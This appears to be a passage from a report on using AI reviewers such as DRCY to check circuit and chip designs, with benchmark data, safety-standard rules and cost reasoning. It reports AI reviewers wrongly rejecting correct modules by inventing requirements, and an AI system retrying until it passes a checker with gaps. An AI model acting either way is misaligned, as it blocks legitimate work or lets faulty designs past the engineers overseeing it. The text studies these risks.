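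AllSpice, which sells DRCY, describes a customer's trial of the tool in *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY*. An unnamed US defence manufacturer ran 11 design reviews over two weeks, some on real designs and some on schematics with planted errors. DRCY flagged 26 issues, including four real faults that had already passed human review. AllSpice reports that it also caught every planted error.

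Those four faults are good evidence that DRCY can add to a human review. The catch rate is much less certain because AllSpice doesn't say how many errors the engineers planted. If they planted five, the true catch rate could be as low as 55% even with a perfect result (one-sided 95% confidence). If they planted 20, the lower limit is 86%. One engineer in the trial said that DRCY caught "a lot of the intentional issues", which is a weaker claim than catching all of them.

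The false alarm rate is just as unclear. It could be anywhere from zero, if the other 22 flags were all planted errors, to 85% of flags, if none of them were planted or real. DRCY did raise some false alarms about parts that the engineers had intentionally left off certain versions of a board. It also sometimes misread a datasheet or fetched one for the wrong variant of a part.

AllSpice's *DRCY AI Design Review* states that DRCY doesn't approve designs and may miss issues, and that engineers make the final decision. But the manufacturer in the trial estimated that DRCY could cut the number of engineers in each review from 12 to 9. DRCY would then replace part of the human review as well as add to it, so its catch rate would matter more.

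### Does an AI reviewer share the designer's blind spots?

Two reviews that each catch 80% of faults each miss 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults. If they miss exactly the same ones, 20% remain and the second review has added nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, 12% of the faults remain.

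Reviewers can miss the same faults even if they never communicate. Suppose half the faults are easy and both reviewers always catch them, while each reviewer independently catches 60% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then catches 80% of all faults. They both miss the same 16% of the hard faults (0.4 × 0.4), so 8% of all faults remain. That is twice the 4% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates (0.2 × 0.2).

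*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this argument to AI code review. A model that reviews another model's code without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself. If the two models also share training data and blind spots, together they miss nearly as much as one would alone.

Measurements support part of this concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are more accurate, or if they share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A team that replaces both its designer and its reviewer with better models may therefore get fewer faults, but the reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

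A designer and a reviewer from the same model don't always make the same mistake. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a model that wrote both a circuit and its testbench. The circuit was right, but the testbench rejected it because the model had got one expected value wrong. Once that value was corrected, the unchanged circuit passed all 132 checks. Somebody can investigate a false alarm like this, but when the design and the test share a mistake, the faulty design passes.

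*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports the most detailed test of AI reviewers for chip logic. Its benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, and each pair has one correct and one faulty module with the same specification. Twelve models judged one module at a time without running a simulation. The last column of the table shows how many of their rejections would be false alarms if one module in ten were faulty.

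| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Rejections that would be false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 83% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Their main weakness was rejecting correct modules, often because they misapplied a rule of the language or added a requirement that wasn't in the specification. GPT-4.1 had a low miss rate largely because it rejected most of the modules it checked, so engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

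These miss rates can't settle the question about blind spots, because no model reviewed its own family's work. Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote most of the faulty modules and people wrote the rest, while all the reviewers came from other model families. Every faulty module had also failed a testbench, so simulation would already have stopped it. A reviewer is most needed at a gate to catch faults that simulation misses, and the benchmark contains none.

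Mahmud also compared real faults with planted ones on the same 42 designs. The 12 reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) but 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). DRCY's results on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it does on real ones.

Asking one model several times helped very little. Three models each reviewed the modules five times. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules, and taking the majority verdict never improved accuracy. DRCY also relies on parallel copies of one review agent. Its merging agent goes beyond counting votes by rechecking doubtful findings against the datasheets, but it can't recheck a fault that no copy reported.

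Combining different models might help more, although the best results leave little room for improvement. A majority vote of three models from different companies got 97.4% of the modules right, the same as the best single model. A rule checker and an AI reviewer probably make a better pair than two AI reviewers, because they check different things. ERC looks for unconnected pins on every run, and an AI reviewer can read the datasheet.

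### How safety standards treat tools

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets a tool confidence level based on whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. The level also depends on how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error.

| Could an error in the tool affect safety? | Chance that the process catches it | Tool confidence level |
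|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

Qualification is formal evidence that a tool is fit for its use. A tool at level 1 doesn't need it. At levels 2 and 3, the evidence can come from a record of past use, an assessment of how the maker developed the tool, validation tests, or development under a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard favours the last two.

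The level depends on how a company uses the tool. Suppose an AI agent draws a chip layout, LVS checks the connections, and engineers then simulate the extracted circuit and review the results. If those later steps would very probably reveal an LVS error, LVS is at level 1. If the company drops them and treats an LVS pass as sufficient, nothing else is likely to catch the error, and LVS moves to level 3. A company that removes a human review therefore needs more evidence about its checker.

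Aviation has a similar principle. DO-254, which covers electronic hardware in aircraft, doesn't require a tool to be qualified if someone independently assesses its output, for example by reviewing it or running a different tool. Without that assessment, design tools may need qualification at the three highest levels of failure severity, and verification tools only at the top two, because a verification tool can miss a fault but can't create one.

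An AI reviewer is hard to qualify by its track record, because the record covers only one version of the model and supplier updates can change the model. Mahmud cites this as a reason the benchmark's results may not last. Even a qualified checker can pass a bad design, because qualification shows only that it applies its rules correctly.

Formal guidance on AI has mostly covered AI inside products. For example, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Advice on AI-generated designs seems to come mostly from researchers and vendors. Liu and colleagues recommend recording where each test came from and keeping hidden tests away from the agent. AllSpice recommends fixed rules for repeatable checks and DRCY for questions that need interpretation.

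Mahmud advises teams to measure false rejections, combine different models and treat a reviewer's explanation as a claim to check. Teams should also have the reviewer write its reasoning before its verdict. This change, together with an instruction to trace the logic step by step, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. When the verdict came first, models sometimes reached the opposite conclusion in the reasoning that followed.

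### Clean reports and less careful people

Human review of a design that has passed the checker adds less if the pass makes the reviewer less careful. Psychologists call this effect automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer monitoring the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had its help did worse at monitoring because they missed events it failed to point out.

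Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

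Neither experiment involved engineers or design checkers, so the size of the effect in design review is unknown, but the conditions are similar. DRCY comments on suspected faults, so a page without comments can look approved, even though AllSpice warns that it isn't. The designers of Sleipner A also trusted plausible numbers from a faulty analysis.

A clean report from the checker could make the engineer less careful, and more faults would then get through. Suppose the checker and the engineer each catch 80% of faults independently, so that 4% remain. If a clean report lowers the engineer's catch rate to 40% on the designs that pass, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% remain. If the engineer signs without looking, 20% remain, although the paperwork lists two reviews. A team can reduce this risk by having engineers write down their own findings before they open the report. It can also plant occasional faults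 to measure how many the engineers catch.

### When a pass is enough

Speed is the main argument for building a design once it passes the checker. An engineering lead in the DRCY trial said the company couldn't have ten engineers spend 40 or 80 hours each checking every connection in a large design. A checker can do that work, and it applies the same rules to the last page as to the first. If a prototype is cheap, building it may also reveal more than another week of review.

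However, speed and consistency help only with faults that the rules cover. A checker that misses a type of fault will miss it every time, and an AI system that retries until it passes will find such gaps more often than an engineer would. Testing a prototype also covers only the conditions on the bench. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, no longer worked properly outside its usual temperature range.

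The argument for expert review is that experts know about requirements that nobody wrote down. An engineer may know, for example, that a product will run on solar power and need more than the standard reset circuit. A checker can apply that knowledge only if someone supplies it. Experts also notice when a specified requirement is wrong.

But experts miss faults too. Trained reviewers had missed the four real faults that DRCY found, and most custom chips need another manufacturing run despite extensive human verification. Once an expert has explained an unwritten requirement, a team can often turn it into a rule and stop relying on somebody to remember it. Expert review is therefore more useful for new kinds of design than for variations on old ones.

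A simple calculation helps to decide between the two. Review is worth its cost when

p × c × L > R

where p is the chance that an accepted design is broken, c is the share of those faults that the reviewer would catch, L is the loss if the design goes ahead, and R is the cost of the review. In the blind test of PCBSchemaGen's checker, 6.7% of the accepted schematics were faulty. If an engineer would catch 80% of those and a day's review costs $800, review pays when a failure would cost more than about $15,000. A prototype board that costs $200 is far below that limit. A production board is probably above it, since Dumont and colleagues put another manufacturing run at tens of thousands of dollars.

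The limit depends heavily on p, and would rise to $100,000 if only 1% of accepted designs were broken. The rate may also vary with the designs. Zou and colleagues found 5.6% on their expert-written tasks and 7.6% on the open-source ones, which use a much wider range of chips. That difference could be due to chance, but a team should still measure p on its own designs, and again after any change to the model.

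| Design | What a pass leaves open | Suitable gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, low-voltage prototype board | Whether it works, which a bench test can show | A pass |
| Smaller version of a trusted logic block | Whether the original was right | A full equivalence proof, then the usual timing and layout checks |
| Production circuit board | Wrong values, missing functions, unusual conditions of use | A pass, then expert review |
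| New custom chip | Errors in the specification, and how blocks interact | Passes at every stage, expert review and named signatures |
| Building, or safety-critical vehicle or aircraft part | Whether the assumed loads and conditions are right | Independent expert review, whatever the checker reports |

The logic block is the main case where passing the checker can replace an expert's review of function, even in an expensive product. People have already established what the original does, and a full proof shows that the new version does the same. The other designs have no such reference, so somebody has to judge whether the checker tested the right things.

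A wrong connection in a circuit like Zou and colleagues' 5,000-watt power converter can start a fire or injure someone. An engineer should review such a design before anyone powers the prototype, even if the board is cheap to replace.
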